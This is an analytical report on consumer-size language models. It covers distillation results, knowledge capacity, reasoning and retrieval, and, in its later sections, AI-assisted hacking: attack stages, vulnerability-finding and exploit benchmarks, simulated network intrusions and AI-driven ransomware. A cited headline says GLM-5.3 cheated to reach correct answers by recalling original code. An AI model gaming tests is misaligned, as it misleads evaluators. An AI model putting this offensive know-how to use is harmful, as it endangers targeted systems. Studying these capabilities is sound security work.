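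Distillation beats ordinary training only if the student trains on fewer tokens than a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who would have to train a teacher just to produce one student does better to spend the whole training budget on the student. Even when the teacher already exists, ordinary training catches up given enough tokens, because the student's size limits both methods. Logit distillation therefore mainly reduces the training needed to produce a good small model, and does little to raise the highest level of ability that model could reach.

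Frontier developers already have a teacher, so they meet the second condition. It is less clear whether consumer-size models stay below the token threshold, because developers train some of them on tens of trillions of tokens, far beyond the range of the experiments. Also, the formula predicts loss on web text, which is an imperfect guide to reasoning.

The Apertus family follows the same pattern. Panferov and colleagues trained three students with about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Training all three, including running the teacher, took about 12 percent of the computation used to train the teacher. On six short-answer benchmarks, the teacher averages 65.0, the 4-billion student 61.5 and the 0.5-billion student 51.8. Qwen3-0.6B averages 52.2, only slightly more than the smallest student, although its training took about 30 times as much computation. The ratio falls to about four if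 all the computation for running the teacher is attributed to the smallest student.

The students also inherited their teacher's weaknesses, so a good student needs a teacher that is strong in the skills the student is meant to learn. On a multilingual test of logical reasoning, the Apertus teacher scores 29.0 percent and its 4-billion-parameter student 29.6, while Qwen3-4B scores 50.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

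The best-known case of reasoning distillation is from January 2025. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then trained six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on 800,000 samples produced with R1. It used no reinforcement learning on the smaller models. The table shows the four based on Qwen, along with R1 and GPT-4o, a leading closed model that did not use long reasoning.

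| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | MATH-500 | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

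The 32-billion-parameter student, with a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, reaches 91 percent of the teacher's score on competition mathematics and 87 percent on both programming and graduate science. The science test is multiple choice with four options, and correcting for guessing lowers the science figure to about 80 percent. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scores well above GPT-4o on mathematics but only slightly above chance on science.

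The 32-billion-parameter student also improved a great deal on the model it came from. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen2.5 32B at 47 on GPQA Diamond and the student at 62. The 47 is for Alibaba's finished chat version, whereas DeepSeek started from the raw base model, so the scores compare two ways of finishing the same model. Scores also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI lists the 14-billion-parameter student at 48, 11 points below DeepSeek's own figure.

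More samples from the same teacher add little. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a model that another team trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base, using nearly twice as many samples. The model averaged 73.1 over four benchmarks, compared with 71.6 for DeepSeek's student.

DeepSeek tested whether the small model could learn this without distillation by running reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps. The result scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, over 25 points below the distilled version, and its earlier attempts with still smaller models had failed. Later results are more favorable to reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares another team's reinforcement-learning version of the same base model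 with DeepSeek's distilled model, and the reinforcement-learning version averages higher, 93.6 to 91.4. Both scores are near the top of the scale, so they are weak evidence about performance on hard problems. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, 2.6 percent above the distilled model on a broad and mostly Chinese set of practical tasks. Distillation is the reliable, low-compute way to make a small reasoning model, but a developer can add reinforcement learning afterwards, and DeepSeek expected this to improve its distilled models substantially.

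### Do students learn ability or only style?

In 2023 there was good reason to doubt that distillation could give a small model much of a large one's ability. Many developers were training small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters often liked the results. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that these models had picked up ChatGPT's style and its way of following instructions, but were worse than ChatGPT at factual accuracy, programming and problem solving, and that raters had trouble seeing the difference. On this view, only a better base model could close the gap.

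The results from R1's students refute the part about programming and problem solving. The students improved on problems with checkable answers, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score. Since 2023, base models had become far better, and students now learned from long written reasoning instead of finished answers.

s1-32B, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built in early 2025, shows how much the base model contributes. According to Chan and colleagues, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only a thousand pieces of reasoning. Epoch AI lists its GPQA Diamond score as 59.6, close to the 62 of the student trained on 800,000 samples. A thousand worked problems cannot contain much physics, chemistry and biology, so most of the knowledge must have been in the base model already. The training taught the model to use that knowledge by reasoning at length. The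 2023 paper was right that base models matter, and its finding about factual accuracy has held up better than its other findings.

### Copying closed models without permission

Providers of closed models generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, but they struggle to enforce this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, 20 times the number of samples used to train R1's students. These figures show the scale of the effort, but measuring how much it improved the resulting models would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

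The s1 project comes close to such a test on a small scale. The researchers trained a Qwen model on a thousand pieces of reasoning from Google's closed Gemini Flash Thinking, and it scored 59.6 on GPQA Diamond, where Alibaba's own chat version scores 47. When they used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, instead, the score rose to 63.6.

Guarding a closed model's outputs has a limited effect, because anyone with enough hardware can instead download a very large open-weight model and use it as a teacher, with full access to its probabilities. Copying a closed model is most valuable when that model is well ahead of every open one, but no public experiment has measured the benefit in that case.

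Not every reasoning model owes its skill to copying. To address the suspicion that its models had absorbed OpenAI's reasoning from the web, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from August 2024. That was a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the Qwen model had no reasoning transcripts to copy. After the training, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, far below R1's 79.8 percent but well above the 7.9 percent scored by Alibaba's own chat version.

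Providers can also hide a model's raw reasoning or alter its outputs so that a student model learns less from them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that a copier can overcome these measures with further training.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, is a good test of what current methods can do, because Meta owned the teacher model and combined all the methods described above. According to Meta's account, which IT-Online reproduces, Meta first trained Glimmer by logit distillation on the outputs of Muse Spark, its much larger closed model, and then on longer texts with more reasoning and agentic work. The last phase mixed ordinary fine-tuning with on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

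The distilled model is about as good as the best models of its size. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* reports 94.7 on the 2026 AIME and 76.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Qwen3.6 27B scores 94.1 and 77.2. Muse Glimmer scores higher at calling tools through a standard interface (75.5 to 62.5) but lower at working in a command line (51.7 to 60.7). Meta has published no score for the same model trained without a teacher, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the distillation added.

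The gap between the student and its teacher is easier to see. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scores the student at 35 on the firm's overall index and Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the teacher, at 57. It also reports that the student does poorly on realistic office work, scoring 953, against 1,000 for the human baseline and 1,141 for Qwen3.6 27B. When the student does not know a fact, it usually makes one up.

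### How many facts fit in a parameter?

Two groups have measured how much information a language model's parameters can store. Both used artificial data, because nobody knows how many bits of information real text contains.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew each detail, such as a birth date or employer, at random from a fixed list, so they knew how much information it contained. A birth month, for example, is one of 12 possibilities, or 3.6 bits. Across many sizes and designs, the models stored about 2 bits of such facts per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

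Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained very small models, with at most about 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). A random string contains no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This measures raw storage of exact sequences. The lower figure measures storage of facts about named people. The model has to connect each fact with the right person, and the biographies may state it in many different wordings.

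At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters could hold 54 billion bits, or 6.75 GB. At 3.6 bits, it could hold about 12 GB, if the result from such small models carries over. Both figures are upper limits, because a real model also needs its parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else. The 6.75 GB figure is also the size of the whole model stored at 2 bits per weight, so it makes sense that facts go missing at that precision. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has room for about 100 times as much.

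Still, 6.75 GB could hold more than 3 billion birth dates, since a date within a span of two centuries takes about 16 bits. Learning them is harder. If a sentence giving a birth date is 10 tokens long and has to appear 1,000 times, 3.4 billion dates would take 34 trillion tokens, about as much as the entire training data of Qwen3 4B. Most facts appear on the web far fewer than 1,000 times, so a small model can have spare room in principle and still fail to learn rare facts. Tirumala and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions, which gives them an advantage here too.

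Distillation does not remove this limit. A developer can have the teacher model repeat a rare fact as often as they like, but the student model still needs room to store it, and the developer has to know in advance which of billions of facts will matter.

### What small models know

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores on the test's current version for two consumer-size models that tie on the firm's overall index. Qwen3.8 27B answers 17 percent of the questions correctly, and Nanbeige4.3-33B answers 12 percent.

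Nanbeige4.3-33B, the larger model, does worse partly because it declines more often. It attempts 29 percent of the questions and Qwen3.8 27B attempts 43 percent, and each gets about two in five of its attempts right. Because it declines more, Nanbeige also has a lower hallucination rate, 18 percent compared with Qwen's 29 percent. This rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A small model can learn to decline questions, even if it can't learn all the answers.

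The best figures for comparing Muse Glimmer with larger models come from an older version of the test, whose scores are not comparable with those above. Artificial Analysis reports an index for that version, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Muse Glimmer has an index of −33 and a hallucination rate of 82 percent, which together imply that it got about 27 percent right. Muse Spark 1.1, from the teacher's family, has an index of 18 and a hallucination rate of 38 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which imply about 41 percent right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model from November 2025, got just over half right, about twice as many as Muse Glimmer.

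Overall scores tend not to show this gap. According to Raschka, correct answers on AA-Omniscience make up only 10 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. A consumer-size model can match a much larger one on the index and still answer far fewer factual questions correctly.

### Reasoning for longer

A small model can use more time on each problem in place of more memory. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to its large base model, the model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with no increase in its size. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

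Repeated attempts also help. On AIME 2024, R1's 7-billion-parameter student gets 55.5 percent right with one attempt. If it makes 64 attempts and gives the most common answer, it gets 83.3 percent, but uses 64 times as many tokens. That score is higher than the 72.6 percent the 32-billion-parameter student gets with one attempt, and the same as that student gets with 64.

Some claims about the benefits of repeated attempts are overstated, though. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter student gradually approaches a 32-billion-parameter one on GPQA Diamond as the number of attempts rises. It counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 90 percent by this measure after eight attempts. Extra attempts are much less useful without a way to recognise the right answer.

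Current small models reason at great length. On the Artificial Analysis tests, Qwen3.8 27B averages 110,000 tokens per task, Inkling 2 Mini 152,000, and Nanbeige4.3-33B 158,000. Artificial Analysis found that even on a cloud service, Qwen3.8 27B takes 38.2 minutes per task on average and costs $3.53. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, scores higher for $0.15 per task.

Running a model at home costs little in electricity but can be slow. By the bandwidth formula, Nanbeige4.3-33B would need at least 78 minutes per task on an M5 Max laptop and 4.7 hours on a machine with 170 GB/s of memory bandwidth. That is acceptable for overnight jobs but not for tasks that need a quick response, and it makes retries slow.

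Developers have found ways to reduce the computation or time that long reasoning takes. The repeated layers in Inkling 2 Mini add computation without adding parameters. The model writes 38 percent more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B for the same overall score, but needs about 2.8 times less computation and finishes a task in 9 minutes on a cloud service. Muse Glimmer comes with a small helper model that proposes 16 tokens at a time, which the main model checks in one pass over its weights. In Meta's tests, this raised the speed on an M5 Max from 27 to 50 tokens per second, which cuts the time for 110,000 tokens from 69 minutes to 37.

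### Looking things up

A search tool can supply a fact that the model never stored, but longer reasoning cannot. The documents it searches sit on a disk, where space is much cheaper than in memory.

Chan and colleagues tested this with almost a thousand pages about medical conditions from the British National Health Service website. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 descriptions of imaginary patients, and each model had to name the condition and choose between self-care, an urgent appointment and the emergency department. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the five most relevant page summaries.

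| Model | Condition, no documents | Condition, with documents | Next step, no documents | Next step, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38 | 54 | 46 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 56 | 56 | 54 |
| o3-mini | 27 | 57 | 54 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44 | 56 | 53 | 51 |

With documents, the small model's gap behind GPT-4o at naming the condition narrows from 11 points to 2. When the researchers also trained it on 2,000 examples of R1's reasoning about such cases, the two models tied at 56. The search contributes to many of the remaining errors, since the five summaries included the right page only 76 percent of the time.

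The result for o3-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI, best illustrates how reasoning and knowledge differ. Of the four models, o3-mini was the worst at naming the condition from memory and the best when given documents. Chan and colleagues looked at its answers and found that it considered too many possible scenarios when it had no evidence.

Documents helped less with choosing the next step. The small model closed part of the gap but still did worse than GPT-4o and o3-mini when all of them had the same pages. The experiment also avoided some limits of search. The relevant facts were already in an organized collection, and the patients' descriptions came from the same pages. A model searching the open web has to choose what to search for and identify reliable sources, and its user loses some of the privacy of running it at home.

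### Which abilities compress well

Small models do best at skills that amount to a general procedure, such as solving equations, writing and debugging code, or calling tools in the right format. A procedure takes up little space for the number of problems it solves, and nearly every training example gives the model more practice at it. But learning one country's capital does not help the model learn the next, so each fact needs its own bits and repetitions in training.

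Tests of R1's students on other tasks fit this explanation. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* reports that distillation improved logical reasoning by 9.5 percent in the Qwen models and 19.9 percent in the Llama models, but overall performance by only 1.6 and 2.7 percent. Some of the students got worse at understanding text and extracting information from it. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) finds that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student slightly outperforms the 70-billion-parameter Llama student on average in reasoning, but scores far lower on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The paper attributes this to the smaller model's weaker memory.

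Of two models of similar size, the more skilled one can know less. Nanbeige4.3-33B solves 30 percent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Qwen3.8 27B solves 6 percent. On a set of very hard academic questions, Nanbeige4.3-33B scores 7 percent and Qwen3.8 27B scores 15 percent. What a small model can do depends heavily on what its developer chooses to train it for.

Muse Glimmer and Nanbeige4.3-33B do worse at open-ended professional work than their other scores would suggest, perhaps because it draws on broad background knowledge and on judgement that developers can't reward with a simple check during training. But the Qwen models of about the same size do clearly better, so the weakness may come from training rather than size. For now, a consumer-size model comes closest to a much larger one when it can test its work, look up facts it lacks and spend longer on the task.

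## What hacking can consumer-size models do?

Consumer-size models can recognise many software flaws once someone shows them the relevant code. They are much less reliable at telling real flaws from imaginary ones, and there is little evidence that they can turn a flaw in a hard target into a working attack. Very large open-weight models can do much more. In Anthropic's tests, the most capable of them succeeded at exploit tasks about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model whose hacking skill prompted international warnings in April 2026.

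### The stages of an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that finding and using a new vulnerability involves several tasks that make very different demands on a model.

The attacker first has to search the target's code, which can run to hundreds of thousands of files, for the parts worth examining. This takes many tokens but not much intelligence, and ordinary software can help, for example by listing the functions that handle data from the network. The second task is to spot what is wrong in a given function, which requires knowledge of common programming mistakes and sometimes careful reasoning about arithmetic. The third is to judge whether the suspected flaw is real, because a check elsewhere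 may make the code safe.

Building the exploit is a longer engineering job. The model has to know the operating system's defences in detail and find a way around each one, though it can run its attempts and see whether they work. An intrusion goes on longer still. The attacker moves from one computer to the next through a network, and the model has to keep track of passwords, dead ends and half-finished steps for hours. (Many real attackers skip the early stages, because a stolen password or an unpatched flaw that everyone knows about is enough.)

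### AISLE's tests of small models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and gave only selected defenders access to the model. Fort responded within days by giving the code behind two of these flaws to smaller, cheaper models. He concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. That conclusion suits his company, AISLE, which builds such a system and sells AI-based security services.

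The first flaw was a 17-year-old mistake in the FreeBSD operating system. A function copied data from a network message into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit, which is one of the oldest kinds of programming mistake. Each model received only that function and a description of where its input came from, and answered in a single call without tools. All eight models found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

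The second was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security. It depends on numbers that wrap around when they get too large, like an old car's mileage counter, so one value can pass two checks that should be mutually exclusive. Only gpt-oss-120b traced the whole chain from an unchecked number to the crash. Gemma 4 31B identified how the program could crash but not how an attacker could trigger it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

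After Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the developers had fixed it. Fort then ran most of the models three times on the repaired code.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
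| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | About 1,000 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Codestral 2508 | Not given | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not given | Yes | Not tested | C+ |

Although gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw, it also called the repaired function vulnerable. A model that calls all code vulnerable would do the same, so finding the flaw doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b can tell flawed code from safe code. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which are much larger, also failed this way, so model size doesn't fully explain the error. The most common mistake was to claim that a negative data length could get past the new check. FreeBSD stores that length as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative.

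Fort also gave more than 25 models a harmless piece of code that resembles a classic database attack. gpt-oss-20b answered correctly, but gpt-oss-120b and most closed models did not. He describes the pattern as close to inverse scaling, where small models beat large ones. One short exercise is weak evidence for such a pattern, and this one is almost certainly in the models' training data. He first ran it in May 2025, and newer Claude models pass it.

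In a follow-up on the FreeBSD flaw, Fort told the models which defences were missing and asked how an attack could work. All seven models he graded chose the right general technique, although gpt-oss-20b's plan relied on some system functions that do not exist. He then asked about the hardest part of the problem, which was that the full attack was more than three times too big for the space available. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting the attack across 15 messages. None of the smaller models proposed that. Some suggested other ways round the limit, but Fort did not try them, so the grades measure how plausible a plan looks to an expert. He says the tests do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

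### Does pointing at the right code do most of the work?

The main objection to these tests is that Fort had already done the searching. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave models less help with the same two flaws by asking them to find the vulnerability in a whole file. It tested three leading closed models and two that Semgrep describes as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts per flaw.

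None of the 80 attempts produced a complete and correct answer. In the best three, Qwen 3.6-plus once described two of the OpenBSD flaw's three parts, and GPT-5.4 twice identified the right FreeBSD function and explained part of the mechanism. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the answers improved sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 went from missing the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts to describing at least two of its parts in all eight. Semgrep also says that AISLE's prompts contained precise hints. Fort acknowledges that some did, including one that suggested considering how numbers wrap around.

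Fort replies that a good system narrows the search automatically. This seems right but incomplete. A program can split a codebase into functions and give them to the model one by one, and a laptop can work through the list unattended for days. The program can even prompt the model about each common type of mistake in turn, which would supply the hints, but it can't avoid false alarms.

Small differences in how well a model tells safe code from vulnerable code determine whether its reports are useful. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, five of which are vulnerable, and the model catches all five. If it also flags 1 percent of the safe functions, it produces about 100 false reports, and one report in 21 is real. If it flags a third of them, the rate at which Qwen3 32B flagged the repaired function, it produces about 3,300 false reports, and only one report in 670 is real. The second case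 is too pessimistic, because a freshly repaired function looks much more like a vulnerable one than ordinary code does.

Running the code helps, since a crash is some evidence of a vulnerability, but it isn't conclusive. noze cites a result from the paper that introduced CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing vulnerabilities, in which experts checked 759 crashes and confirmed nine new vulnerabilities. Doubtful reports are less of a problem for attackers than for defenders, because attackers need only one flaw that works and can ignore the doubtful reports, while the software's maintainers have to deal with all of them.

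Both companies' tests were also artificial. Fort's models had a single call and no tools, and Semgrep used one simple prompt per file, whereas Anthropic let Mythos Preview run code, form a theory about a flaw, test it and try again. Tests that give a small model the same freedom would be more informative.

### A full code review on a laptop

Nohl's *Beyond Fable* tests a more realistic setting. He reviewed two real web applications, one for finance and one for voting, with two local models on a MacBook with an M4 chip and 32 GB of memory. The better model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. It finished reviewing each application in under 90 minutes without human help.

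| Model | Where it ran | Findings, finance app | Findings, voting app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Laptop | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Laptop | 17 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | Cloud | 49 | 19 |

These are raw counts, and Nohl warns that an equal number of findings does not mean equal ability. Security experts and a developer team looked at the quality of the findings, but nobody established how many of each model's findings were real. False alarms therefore raise a model's count. Qwen3.6 also tended to exaggerate how serious flaws were, but it found real problems that the larger models missed, including one that let the finance app send requests without proof of who was asking.

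Claude, a much larger model, helped the local models by dividing the review into six small tasks and writing the instructions for each. It worked from lists of files and routes rather than from the code itself. When Nohl gave the Gemma model one large task instead, its results were incomplete and it lost track of its instructions. An attacker could write such instructions by hand or reuse somebody else's, so the need for a larger model is a weak barrier. A more important limitation is that the models reviewed web apps for common mistakes, which is far easier than finding a new flaw in an operating system. Nohl also didn't ask the models to exploit anything.

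### Very large open-weight models

The strongest evidence on exploits and intrusions comes mostly from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It concerns models too large to fit in any consumer computer's memory, so it isn't direct evidence of what a 30-billion-parameter model on a laptop can do.

AISI's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion parameters, like its successor GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion. The 70 short test tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI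 had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The gap is bigger on longer attacks. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just can't carry out a long plan.

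CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise puts the model's overall hacking ability level with that of a closed model from four months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview, 21.4 percent to 57.2 percent, on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In this test, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, where the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden text, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 percent and Mythos Preview 65.6 percent. By contrast, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering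 vulnerabilities. The results aren't exactly comparable because each company used its own benchmark, but they suggest that open-weight models catch up at finding vulnerabilities before they catch up at exploiting them.

Kimi K3 does better than GLM-5.2 on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | ExploitBench (%) | Average steps in The Last Ones (of 32) |
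|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About 750 | 21 to 24 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 32 | 17 |
| Best closed models | Not published | 57 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, on a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It can therefore sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

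GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap on exploits within weeks. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so capable, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 exploit attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. Anthropic has an interest in warning about GLM-5.3 because it sells competing closed models, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a September 17 assessment.

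Long intrusions remain harder for GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of an attack but solved no challenge in the suite.

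GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 without adding parameters. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the two share a base model and that Z.ai credits all the gains to further training, mainly reinforcement learning. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model only 320 billion parameters, probably by confusing it with GLM-5.3-Flash.) If training alone can add this much hacking skill to a large model, it can presumably add some to a small one.

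The other detail suggests the opposite. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in well-known open-source code, the model often wrote out the original from memory and compared the two versions. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A consumer-size model can store far less of this code, so it would lose much of the advantage, which no model has on private or newly written code.

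### Tests of models that fit at home

Researchers have studied smaller models less than larger ones. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey in which only about a quarter of the papers on hacking with language models tested local or small ones. The rest mostly used GPT-4 or similar closed models, often on puzzles whose prompts contained hints.

McGrath built a benchmark for local models around Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop used for training. He gave each model two simple tools, five to ten turns, and 100 attempts at each of eight challenges. Five of the six models in the main runs have 24 to 32 billion parameters. He had dropped three others, gpt-oss-20b and models with 14 billion and 3 billion parameters, because they could not call the tools reliably. That would rule them out as hacking agents in this bare setup, whatever they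 know about security, though software that forces their output into a valid format might fix the problem. McGrath also found that all six models already knew about Juice Shop, so success there is weak evidence that they could hack an unfamiliar target.

xOffense, a system from 2025, uses several copies of Qwen3 32B, trained on examples of hacking work, to attack practice machines together. It completed about 79 percent of the subtasks, more than earlier systems built on other models. Practice machines contain known weaknesses planted on purpose, and completing most subtasks is easier than completing an attack. Still, the result shows that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way can carry out many of the routine steps.

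Raising the memory budget to 128 GB does not necessarily help. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) gave several models ten targets, including an online shop and a bank, with up to 25 million tokens per target. The April version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, did not fully exploit any of them. A copy compressed to 2.4 bits per weight to fit a laptop would be unlikely to do better. The July update is much stronger at command-line work and might well do better on these targets too.

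Lebovic's other finding is more useful to someone with modest hardware. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 each did worse alone than Claude Opus 4.7, but they matched it when the better of their two results was counted on each target, because they tended to succeed on different targets. Nohl saw a similar pattern in code review, where all the models together found far more than any single one. A home user can run several small models one after another on the same machine, though this takes longer.

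Time is a constraint for long attacks. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network. Most of those are probably text the model rereads at each step, which a home computer can keep in its key-value cache. If 5 percent were new text, the model would write 5 million tokens. A 15 GB dense model would need at least 34 hours to do that on an M5 Max laptop and more than five days on a machine with 170 GB/s of memory bandwidth. A patient attacker could accept either delay, but would find it hard to react quickly when a defender does something unexpected.

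Difficulty with long tasks is probably a bigger obstacle than speed. Qwen3.8 27B fails at almost all of the long command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Nanbeige4.3-33B does much better, so models of this size can clearly do more than most of them do now, and the best results keep improving. Most of the consumer-size models in the security tests above date from April 2026 or earlier, so the results understate what the newest ones can do.

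In tests of other models too, exploiting flaws proved harder than finding them. When the security company Forescout tested a range of models, all of them completed two vulnerability-research tasks, half of them built a simple exploit on their own, and only two succeeded in a more complex case.

### Malware with a local model, and models that copy themselves

A model can be useful in malware without discovering anything new. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported a program it called PromptLock, which used gpt-oss-20b to write small scripts to search a victim's files, choose the interesting ones, and copy or encrypt them. ESET described it as the first known ransomware powered by AI. Researchers at New York University then said it was their own experiment, and nobody has linked it to a real attack.

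A competent programmer could have written the scripts in an afternoon. But the model can write somewhat different code for each victim, which makes the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise. It also doesn't depend on a commercial service, so there is no account for a company to close. However, the weights of gpt-oss-20b take up more than 10 GB, too much to copy onto most computers unnoticed, so an attacker would more likely run the model on another machine and have the malware send it requests.

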